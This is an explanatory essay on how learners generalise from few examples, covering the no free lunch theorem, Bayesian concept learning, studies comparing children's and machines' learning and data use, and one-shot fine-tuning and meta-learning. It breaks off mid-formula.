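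Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that, loosely, any two learning methods each do better than the other on unseen cases for equally many target rules. This holds even if one method is cross-validation, in which engineers try several procedures on held-back examples and keep the best, and the other is the same except that they keep the worst. Every method is right on 50% of unseen cases when averaged over all possible yes-or-no rules.

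The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is quick at everything. It also means that a learner without any preferences cannot generalize to a new case, whether it has seen one example or a million.

The no free lunch theorem does not rule out one method that learns quickly on all the tasks people care about, because it averages over all possible rules, and nearly all of those are patternless. Of all strings of bits of a given length, at most about one in a million has a description that is 21 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data, by contrast, are highly compressible, and that neural networks are already biased towards simple patterns. To test this, they rearranged tables of data about flight delays, advertisement clicks and other subjects into images, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The tables have no spatial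 structure, but the networks' bias towards simple rules was enough to guarantee most of the accuracy they achieved. GPT-3 and language models with random weights also gave higher probabilities to number sequences with short descriptions.

These results are good evidence that one broad preference can help with many unrelated tasks. The networks still trained on whole tables, though, so the results are not examples of one-shot learning. A preference for simplicity removes an enormous number of candidates but usually leaves many simple ones.

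Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object on more philosophical grounds that the theorem treats a learning algorithm as working from data alone, so any bias must be hidden inside it and needs its own justification. Many standard algorithms also take a model, meaning a set of assumptions, as input each time someone uses them. The same algorithm can then be a sensible way to learn under very different assumptions. This weakens the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues that the theorem favours specialists. A learner needs assumptions that suit its tasks, but one set of assumptions may suit very many tasks.

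### The number game

*A Bayesian framework for concept learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) uses a simple game to study how people can learn a concept from a few positive examples. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. It shows the player one or more accepted numbers, chosen at random, and the player judges which others it would accept.

The Bayesian approach gives every candidate rule a prior probability and then updates it:

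probability of a rule after the examples ∝ prior probability × probability of those examples if the rule is true

If a rule accepts |h| numbers and the program is equally likely to show any of them, the probability of n particular examples is (1/|h|)^n, or zero if the rule excludes any of the examples. This is the size principle: among rules that fit all the examples, those that accept fewer numbers make the examples more probable, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

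Suppose the program shows 16. Six numbers from 1 to 100 are powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and fifty are even, so the probability of seeing 16 is 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers". The example favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. If the program then shows 8, 2 and 64, the ratio becomes (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, explains this preference for powers of two as avoiding suspicious coincidences. It would be surprising for a program that accepted every even number to show four powers of two.

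There are many other candidates. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of Tenenbaum's model, includes 34 mathematical rules and all 5,050 ranges of consecutive numbers. The mathematical rules share two thirds of the prior probability equally, and the ranges share the rest. After 16 alone, the model gives these probabilities:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Probability after seeing 16 |
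|---|---|---|
| Powers of four | 3 | 33% |
| Powers of two | 6 | 16% |
| Squares | 10 | 10% |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 10% |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 8% |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 4% |
| Even numbers | 50 | 2% |
| 16 and nothing else | 1 | under 1% |

After one example, the model has not identified the rule. The leading candidate has a probability of only a third, and would be ruled out if the next number were 8. But the model can still make useful predictions by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that accept a given number. It gives 64 a 74% chance of belonging, 32 a 34% chance, 17 a 15% chance and 87 almost none.

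The last row of the table shows how much the prior matters. "16 and nothing else" fits the example better than any other rule, since under it the program could only have shown 16. Its probability is still below 1%, because the model gave it a tiny prior as one of thousands of ranges. Murphy gives a similar case for the four examples. "Powers of two except 32" accepts only five numbers, so it fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 about twice as well as "powers of two" does. People reject it because it is unnatural, which only a prior can express.

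A different prior can also change which rule the player prefers. Suppose a player starts out believing that even numbers are ten times as likely as powers of two. After seeing 16, this player still slightly prefers even numbers, by 10 to 8.3, but after all four examples prefers powers of two by about 480 to 1. If the player had started at 10,000 to 1, they would still prefer even numbers by about 2 to 1 after four examples. A child who has never heard of powers of two in effect gives them a prior of zero, and no number of examples will raise it. Murphy's other illustration uses the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from an arithmetic rule, 400 is a likely member and 1183 is not. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 is likely and 400 is not.

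The size principle also assumes that the program picks its examples from the numbers it accepts. If somebody drew numbers at random and the program only labelled them, any coincidence among the numbers would come from the draw and would not be evidence about the rule. In Murphy's example of this case, three rules remain after the learner sees 16, 8, 2 and 64: powers of two, even numbers, and all numbers. With equal priors, the learner would give 88 a probability of 2/3 and 87 a probability of 1/3, and seeing more powers of two would not change this. A person who demonstrates a task normally chooses to show a success, so a learner can conclude more from the demonstration than from a chance observation with the same label.

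In Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, eight people played the game much as the model predicts. Their ratings were vague after one number and nearly all-or-nothing after four that fitted a simple rule. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 47% for a learner that always chose the smallest rule that fitted. The study was small, and Tenenbaum tuned two of the model's settings. He also supplied the candidate rules, so the model does not explain how people come to have them.

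Older language models, at least, played differently from people. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-mini, given a single number, mostly accepted only that number. With four examples, its answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's were. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, and found little sign of the size principle when the models were simply asked the question. When the prompt listed each number's properties, for example that 64 is even, a square and a power of two, GPT-4o's answers came very close to people's. Gaps in what the models knew about the numbers did not explain the difference. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and may be a poor guide to current ones, but the second result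 suggests that knowledge speeds up learning only if the learner uses it to form candidate rules.

### Learning a prior from other tasks

Tenenbaum wrote the candidate rules by hand, but a learner can also learn its prior from experience. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) considers a learner that meets many related tasks, such as telling a handwritten A from all other characters, or a B from all others. A program that first removes small rotations and shifts makes all these tasks easier, including those for characters it has never seen. A learner that had worked only on the letter A could not tell whether this step helps in general or only with A.

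Baxter's learner starts with a family of sets of candidate rules. It receives m examples of each of n tasks and looks for the set whose best rules do well across all n tasks. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, this set will very probably also contain good rules for most new tasks from the same source. The learner then has to search only that set, so it needs fewer examples of the next task.

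The savings are easiest to see in a neural network. Suppose all the tasks share a large part with W weights, which turns the input into k features, and each task has its own small output layer that combines those features. Leaving out constants and the required accuracy, the number of examples per task that is enough grows as

k + W/n

The tasks divide the cost of the shared weights among them. With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, this gives:

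| Training tasks (n) | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

Once the learner has learned the features, a new task needs about 10 examples. The real bounds have large constants, so only the proportions are meaningful. The guarantee for new tasks also requires the number of training tasks to grow with W, so the last row is the relevant one. The learner in that row has used 110,000 examples so that its next task will take 10 instead of about 10,000.

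Baxter also reports an experiment in which a system learned from 400 Japanese characters how to measure the similarity between two characters, then used that measure unchanged to learn 2,600 others. Meta-learning follows the same principle, with developers training a system on many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly.

The same idea has a Bayesian form. Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, treats the mix of tasks in the world as the true prior, which a learner can estimate by sampling tasks. Someone who has played 1,000 rounds of the number game and found that 400 of the rules involved powers can start the next round with a prior of about 40% for such rules.

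Baxter's guarantee covers only the average error over tasks from one source. If the best available rules have an average error of 2%, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have an error of 20% or more. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from other sources, so it doesn't apply when a robot that has practised only with rigid objects first handles string. Somebody also has to choose the family of rule sets that the learner searches. If the family contains only the set of all possible rules, the learner can't narrow its search, however many tasks it sees. Baxter argues that choosing a family is often much easier than choosing the right features directly. An engineer can assume that a neural network will find some useful features, even if the engineer doesn't know what they are.

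### Where prior knowledge comes from

Fast learning of one task therefore depends on earlier knowledge. In animals, some of this knowledge comes from evolution. A rat that falls ill just once after eating something with a new flavour will often avoid that flavour afterwards. It is much slower to connect the illness with a light or a sound that accompanied the meal. Food made the rat's ancestors ill and lights did not, so rats start life with a strong prior about what causes illness.

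Learners also gain prior knowledge from experience as they develop. A child who has handled cups for several years knows that they are hard, hold liquid and fall when let go, so a demonstration of a new cup only has to show how the lid works. Pretraining gives an AI system comparable experience from text, images or recordings of other tasks. Engineers can also design knowledge into a system. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately what a horse looks like on the left and on the right. Baxter notes that experts have usually supplied such built-in assumptions, or biases, by hand, so the results are limited by what the experts know and how well they can encode it.

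Some kinds of prior knowledge take more effort to build into a system than others. A preference for simple rules takes little effort and helps with almost every task, but it rarely narrows the candidate rules enough for one example to identify the right one. Detailed knowledge of kitchens can do that for a kitchen chore but is of little use in a garage. To learn from one example in kitchens, garages and everywhere else, a system would need a great deal of detailed knowledge, or knowledge at a middle level of generality that applies in all of these places, such as how solid objects move and what people usually want.

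### What one demonstration leaves open

Even a learner with good priors may not know which features of a demonstration matter. In another of Tenenbaum's experiments, people saw a toy animal and heard "Here is a blicket." If the toy is a dalmatian, a blicket could be a dalmatian, a dog or any animal. People who saw one example spread their guesses over similar toys, while those who saw three dalmatians quickly settled on the narrowest meaning. Murphy makes the same point with the number 16. It is close to 17, shares a digit with 6, and is a power of two like 32, so "similar to 16" has no meaning until the learner knows which similarity counts.

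Household chores are much less tidy than numbers. Suppose a person picks up a red mug with the left hand, turns it upside down and puts it on the second shelf, next to a plate. If ten features of this scene could each be essential or incidental, the demonstration fits 2^10 = 1,024 readings. If the person repeats the task with a blue mug, the right hand and no plate nearby, three features turn out to be incidental and 128 readings remain.

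Repeating the demonstration exactly would not eliminate any of the possible interpretations. By the size principle, five red mugs in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if colour didn't matter, so the robot could wrongly infer that it does. Varied demonstrations are better for this reason. A robot that gets only one has to rely on its prior that people seldom sort mugs by which hand they used.

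The video lacks some of the information the robot needs. The person may have turned the mug over to keep out dust or out of habit, and the robot cannot see what the person would have done if the shelf had been full. The instruction "mugs go upside down, on any shelf with room" would supply most of the missing information, if the robot can already interpret it.

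## Do people really learn from far less data than machines?

People usually need far less practice than a machine to learn a new task, though they start with years of experience that a network with random weights lacks. Counting that experience makes the gap much smaller for some tasks, but not for language. Researchers can estimate all the words a person or a model has ever taken in, and today's large models have taken in at least thousands of times as many as any person.

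### Learning a word from one hearing

The best-known evidence that children learn from single examples is Carey and Bartlett's *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), in which nursery teachers used "chromium" for olive green during ordinary classroom activities. A teacher would point out two trays and ask a child to bring the chromium one, "not the red one, the chromium one". The 19 three-year-olds heard this once, and nobody told them they were supposed to learn anything. A researcher tested them seven to ten days later.

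When the researcher asked for the chromium one among nine colours, 8 of the 19 children chose olive. But 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word also chose it, so the difference could easily be chance. Other tests gave somewhat better evidence. Eight children could reliably say which words named colours, and four of them accepted "chromium" as one while rejecting the nonsense word "tearval". One child called olive "crum". Carey and Bartlett called this quick, partial learning "fast mapping". Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more from their teachers. After that, one child had learned its full meaning and eight showed no sign of having learned anything.

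Fewer than one child in ten in the study linked the word to the right colour. In *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, Swingley (2010) therefore says that the study, which became famous for showing how fast children learn, has been misread. Researchers made later experiments easier for the children by teaching the words more explicitly, testing sooner and often offering only two objects to choose from. Swingley argues that children learn many everyday words only after a long series of encounters.

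Earlier knowledge made a large difference. Carey and Bartlett describe a 1978 dissertation by Mabel Rice, who worked with 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. They needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red" and 52 for "green". When Rice then taught them to tell the two apart, four children had still not managed it after 1,000 trials, and the others took 430 on average. In Carey and Bartlett's own study, children who knew only one colour word did as well with "chromium" as those who knew nine or more. Children apparently take a long time to discover that words can name colours, but can then learn new colour words quickly.

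### Recognising a new character

Handwritten characters allow a more even comparison because people and machines can work from the same picture. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In the main test, a person or program saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, all drawn by someone else. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

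Their own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a short set of drawing instructions that specify how many strokes it has, which simple movements make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts in relation to the others. BPL used images and recordings of people's pen strokes from 30 other alphabets to learn which movements and arrangements are common. Given a new character, it searches for instructions that could have produced the image. It then calculates how probable each of the 20 candidates would be if somebody followed the same instructions in slightly different handwriting.

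| Learner | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network, trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% | – |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | – |
| Prototypical network (tested in 2019) | 13.7% | 30.8% and 29.3% |

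The people in the study had no such training session, only their ordinary experience of reading and drawing. They also answered quickly and got no bonus for accuracy, so people could probably do better than the 4.5% error rate. BPL could also draw new versions of a character, and judges asked to pick out the machine's drawings were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The last row comes from *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019). By then researchers had reported error rates of around 4% or lower for several networks, but mostly on an easier test, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. They had also quadrupled the number of training characters by rotating each one. A prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions and 13.7% on the original test. One network beat BPL on characters from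 a single alphabet, with an error rate of 1.5%, but it was trained on the enlarged set with additional distortions of the images.

Deep networks have since come close to the best possible score on one-shot classification, according to *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024), though few attempts to make one model both classify and draw have succeeded. These networks still tend to need training on many other characters first. The networks in *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) can draw a new version of a character after seeing one example, but they were trained on nearly 1,500 characters (all of Omniglot except three per alphabet), whereas most people can read one or two alphabets.

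On this test, machines caught up with people in accuracy after one example, but all except BPL needed more training data beforehand than people did. BPL needed less because its designers built in knowledge of how pens work. This is good evidence that suitable prior knowledge can replace a lot of training data, but we learn little from it about how a more general learner could acquire such knowledge.

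Training on huge amounts of general data does not guarantee success with unfamiliar characters either. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text could recognise a character after a change such as rotation. For the Malayalam script, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted 34% of the true matches with no examples and 85% with a few. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 38% with no examples to 34% with a few. Newer versions of both models have since been released.

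### Learning an Atari game

Video games let us directly compare how much practice people and machines need. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to spend at least 15 minutes playing one of four Atari games that was new to them. They told the players only which keys to use. They compared the players with a Double Deep Q-Network (DDQN), which starts with random weights and learns by trial and error from the screen and the score.

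Within a few minutes, people scored higher in all four games than the network did after 115 hours. In three of the games, some people matched a professional tester who had practised for two hours. The network overtook people in two of the four games after hundreds of hours.

Tsividis and colleagues then changed what players of one game, Frostbite, knew beforehand. In it the player jumps between ice floes while avoiding or catching animals. These are the average scores in the first attempt:

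| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Normal game | 356 |
| Animals blurred into plain shapes | 417 |
| After watching a good player for 86 seconds | 1,144 |
| After reading the instruction manual | 1,848 |

A single demonstration roughly tripled the score and helped about as much as five minutes of practice. The manual may have helped more, although the margins of error overlap. The manual gave players no moves to copy, which suggests that people were learning how the game works as well as imitating.

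Blurring the animals made no reliable difference, so knowing what a fish is doesn't seem to matter much, though more basic assumptions do. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game to hide which things were objects and which surfaces a player could stand on or climb. People took about 2 minutes to finish the normal game and more than 20 when the main visual cues were gone. They still knew about space, movement, and cause and effect, so even this didn't test people without prior knowledge.

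A larger study followed, with 300 people and 90 simpler games. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Part of this gap was inevitable, because people usually finished within 1,000 actions, and DDQN is still pressing buttons at random at that point.

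The same study tested a program called EMPA that begins with some of the knowledge people have. It assumes that each game has types of objects, rules for what happens when two types touch, and conditions for winning and losing. It keeps track of which rules fit what it has seen, and deliberately brings together objects it hasn't yet seen interact. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed at many of the games.

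EMPA had a considerable advantage, though, because it received a list of the objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it searched for rules in the same language the games were written in. *Building AIs that learn and think like people* argues that much of the program is hard-coded and tuned to these games, and would not work on real Atari games. Still, the result shows that a program can learn as fast as people in a small world when its assumptions fit that world well.

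Later networks have closed much of the gap without so much built-in knowledge. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, learns to predict what will happen in a game, then uses those predictions to plan and to learn more from past experience. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human tester's score on 15. It did very badly on some of the others, such as Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore. It scored about 100 in that game, against the tester's roughly 70,000. The comparison of "minutes against hundreds of hours" was accurate for the networks of 2017, but the remaining gap is mainly in games where a player has to guess what is worth trying.

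### How many words children and language models get

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on their surroundings. Once they are old enough, keen readers add perhaps ten million words a year. The last column compares these totals with the roughly ten trillion words of text used to train Llama 3.

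| Person | Words so far | Llama 3's words as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1,700,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 170,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 330,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 25,000 |

Frank estimated that language models train on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children receive, and at least 1,000 times as much as well-read adults. Those models had trained on about a trillion tokens. The gap has since grown because developers have collected more text, not because machines have become worse learners.

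In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that leading models train on close to a million times as much data as a person encounters by adulthood. He assumes that a person encounters about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 40 trillion tokens the ratio would be 200,000, so it is close to a million only in the upper part of that range.

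These ratios compare how much data each learner received, not how much it needed. A leading model also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, more than any 20-year-old knows. A fair comparison would stop the model's training when it was as good as the person, but nobody can say exactly when that is. Frank notes that researchers usually test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help, but expects a gap to remain under better tests. A child who has heard only a few million words can learn the rules of a new board game. When Frank was writing, language models trained on that much text produced mostly incoherent sentences and could not learn from examples in their input.

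### Learning to drive

Patel's other main comparison is driving. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life as training.

Sixteen years contain roughly 93,000 waking hours, so Patel's claim implies between 93 million and 930 million hours for the machines. By mid-2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software switched on. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla:

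| Machine experience | Multiple of 20 hours | Multiple of 16 waking years |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, about 7 million hours | 330,000 | 70 |
| Tesla, about 330 million hours | 17 million | 3,600 |

Patel's figure fits Tesla's fleet but is too high for Waymo's driving on real roads, although Waymo has also trained on billions of simulated miles. Neither number measures training data, because most of these miles were uneventful and were driven by software that could already drive. The person and the software also reach different levels of skill. Someone with 20 hours' practice is among the riskier drivers on the road, and no company could run a taxi service with drivers at that level.

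Counting childhood as training therefore shrinks the data gap by a factor of nearly 5,000, to somewhere between tens and thousands of times. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche describes the teenager as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Knoche attributes much of the remaining gap to the small computers inside cars, which can only run small networks, because small networks need more data than large ones to reach the same standard.

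Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post criticises, agreed that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with a company's entire data set. But Byrnes pointed out that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, train it on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive a real car in 30 hours. If that were possible, it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche accepted that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but saw a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged model would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computers.

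Byrnes's version is the better test because it lets both learners build up experience beforehand. No machine has passed it, but we don't know why. Machines may need a better algorithm, a larger network or the right kind of earlier experience.

Patel makes a related argument about skills that a model learns after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write sample solutions and marking schemes, and a model may attempt a single practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while an educated person can learn a new programming language with far less help. Both the person and the model start with broad knowledge, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. However, the evidence is mostly job advertisements and the revenue of data suppliers, and a company that will run a model billions of times has good reason to overtrain it. The argument also concerns skills that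 training puts into the weights, not what a finished model can learn from its input.

### Whether evolution was a kind of pretraining

Frank's first possible explanation for the language gap is that evolution gave infants some "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or brains built to acquire it quickly. On this view, comparing a baby with a randomly initialised network leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that count as part of the baby's training.

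Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is too high, since the genome has about three billion letters and each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. A model with five trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Patel concludes that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime.

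This rules out inherited vocabulary or anything else that takes a lot of space, but it leaves room for a powerful prior, because useful assumptions can be very short. A convolutional network's built-in assumption about position, for example, takes a few lines of code and greatly reduces the number of photographs the network needs for training. EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact are also compact, and Tsividis and colleagues estimated that human-like abilities of this kind could make learning a thousand times as efficient.

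Evolution probably explains much of why people learn from less data than machines, but the gap within a lifetime is still real. If babies inherit good assumptions, they need less data than a network without them. Counting their ancestors' experience would be reasonable when asking what it took to produce a fast learner, but then the machine's total should also include the experience of the engineers who designed it and whatever those engineers inherited from their own ancestors.

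### How much the senses add

A child hears the word "cup" while seeing, holding and dropping one. Counting only words ignores most of what children take in, and the total is much larger if it includes what they see and touch.

Neuroscientists have estimated that each human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for around 200 million seconds, so one eye has sent about 2 × 10^15 bits. Forty trillion tokens of text contain perhaps 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at about four bits per token after excluding predictable spelling and grammar. By this count, the child has received about 12 times as much information through one eye as a model receives from that text.

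But a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits and learns almost nothing from them. For this reason, the essayist Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that raw sensory totals are meaningless, and that attempts to measure a picture's content usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel, also counting in tokens, puts a whole childhood of sensory experience at tens to hundreds of billions. By that estimate, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have received roughly 100 to 4,000 times as much data as a child. The answer depends almost entirely on how much of what people see is repetition, which nobody has measured well.

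Patel and Gwern both point to people who are blind or deaf. If intelligence came from the quantity of sensory data, people born blind should be far behind, and they are not. This is a strong argument against explaining general intelligence by the amount of visual data, but a weaker one against explaining it by sensory data as a whole, because blind children still handle objects, hear voices and move around. Patel also says that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words, but signs are words too, and a deaf child with signing parents may see plenty of them.

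### Choosing what to learn

Children ask questions and try things out, while a language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. Choosing what to learn from can, in theory, greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a light comes on at some point as a dial is turned through 1,000 positions. A learner that can choose which positions to test can find that point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. A learner that sees random positions needs about a hundred to narrow the range to roughly 20 positions, and thousands to be reasonably sure of the exact point.

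Gwern doubts that children gain much from choosing what to explore, because their choices look so poor. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and Gwern once spent weeks making Mario jump into a pit to hear the sound effect. These examples show that children don't explore optimally, but exploration can help without being optimal. In EMPA's games, deliberately trying untested combinations made the difference between solving a game and making no progress.

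Frank suggests that conversation helps children learn language, because adults simplify what they say and respond to the child. Changing a model's training material does not by itself reproduce this. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small language model trained first on dialogue and then by reinforcement learning, but neither step was enough to make it communicative. The model still did not need anything from the other speaker, so the role of real conversation remains untested.

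### Whether a larger network would need less data

The human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse corresponds to one weight, which is a very rough assumption, the brain is about 20 times as large as a five-trillion-weight model. Larger networks learn more from the same data, so size might explain the gap between how much data people and machines need.

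Patel tests this with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the error that no model can avoid. A/N^0.34 is the error due to the network's limited size, where N is the number of weights and A is a constant. B/D^0.28 is the error due to limited data, where D is the number of training tokens and B is a constant. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term.

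If the network were infinitely large, the size term would disappear, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total error. The training data could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. An infinite network would still need more than a tenth of the data, so Patel reasonably concludes that size alone cannot explain a gap of thousands or more.

However, the law describes models that read each text about once. Reading the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text. If the two savings multiplied, they would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 34, and a 25,000-fold gap would still be more than 700-fold. A different training method could follow a different curve. Gwern proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied data sets, with unusually large changes to the weights at each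 step. He labels the idea "unlikely", and no one has shown that it works at that scale.

### Training a network on a child's experience

The most direct way to test these explanations is to train a network on what a child sees and hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn on the head of one child, Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings contain more than 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. They cover only about 1% of Sam's waking hours.

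The model turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training moved the lists closer together when a frame and an utterance had occurred at the same moment, and further apart when they had not. "Ball" occurred with many backgrounds but often with a ball in view, so training gradually linked the word to the object. In a test with four pictures, the model chose the one that matched a word about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised some objects in pictures unlike those in Sam's home.

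Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways. The study supports this for connecting common nouns with things a child often sees, which it shows doesn't require built-in knowledge of language or billions of pictures. But Sam at two could also understand sentences, ask for things and hold a conversation, which the model couldn't do.

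The BabyLM Challenge does something similar for text. Competitors train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder version (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). One of the main tests gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. In the first round, in 2023, the organisers found that the winning design scored higher on their tests than models trained on trillions of words. Arranging the text from easy to hard, as parents and schools do, helped very little.

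So a model can learn a good part of grammar without trillions of words. But competitors make up for scarce data with computation. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the standard rules let a model go through its text ten times and set no limit on computing power. A model can therefore process a billion words in total. The organisers found in 2024 that entries using more computation tended to score higher.

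*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which also cover basic facts about the world, keeping track of objects in a story, and whether models learn words in the same order as children. None of them tests whether a model can learn the rules of a new board game and play it. Doing so is quite ordinary for a five-year-old who has heard 60 million words, and it is the kind of learning for which a large gap in data between children and models is still hardest to explain away.

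## How does a trained AI system pick up a new task, and does the skill stay?

A trained system can pick up a new task through changes to its weights, or from examples in its input while the weights stay fixed. Language models can learn from examples in their input very quickly, often from just one, but they lose what they learned once the examples are no longer there. Changes to the weights last longer, but they can damage skills the model already had.

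One small task can illustrate all the methods. Suppose an office writes 14 March 2025 as C14/25. A model that has never seen this format is given that single example and must convert 9 July 2026. The office's rule is a letter for the month (A for January, B for February and so on), then the day, then the last two digits of the year, so the answer is G09/26. But the C could also be the fourth letter of "March", which would make July Y, or the office might put a C in front of every date. The example also doesn't show whether to write the ninth of the month as "9" or "09".

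### Fine-tuning on one example

Fine-tuning uses the example as more training data. Suppose the model reads "14 March 2025" and gives the demonstrated answer, C14/25, a probability of 0.001, which makes the error about 6.9. After enough training steps, the probability may reach 0.99 and the error 0.01. But the error is measured only on this date, so a model that answered C14/25 to every date would have the same low error.

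More varied training text helps a language model use a new fact as well as repeat it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained small Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw only the bare statement, repeated in two fixed layouts. These models could often repeat the fact but not use it, for example to work out that a Zorvathine container could not hold liquid nitrogen. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer that contained the fact than when the answer had to be right. For models trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

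The equivalent for the date format would be a page of conversions, explanations and questions, but whoever writes that page must already know the rule. O'Neill and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, write their examples from the stated facts. If all anyone has is C14/25, the writer must work out the rule before fine-tuning begins, and that is the difficult part of learning from one example.

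### Training a model to be easy to train

Meta-learning prepares a model for this situation in advance. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known method, MAML, which is designed to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few steps of fine-tuning.

To apply it here, developers would invent thousands of date formats. For each format, an inner loop takes the starting weights θ and makes one ordinary fine-tuning step on the example:

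θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the error on the example, at θ)

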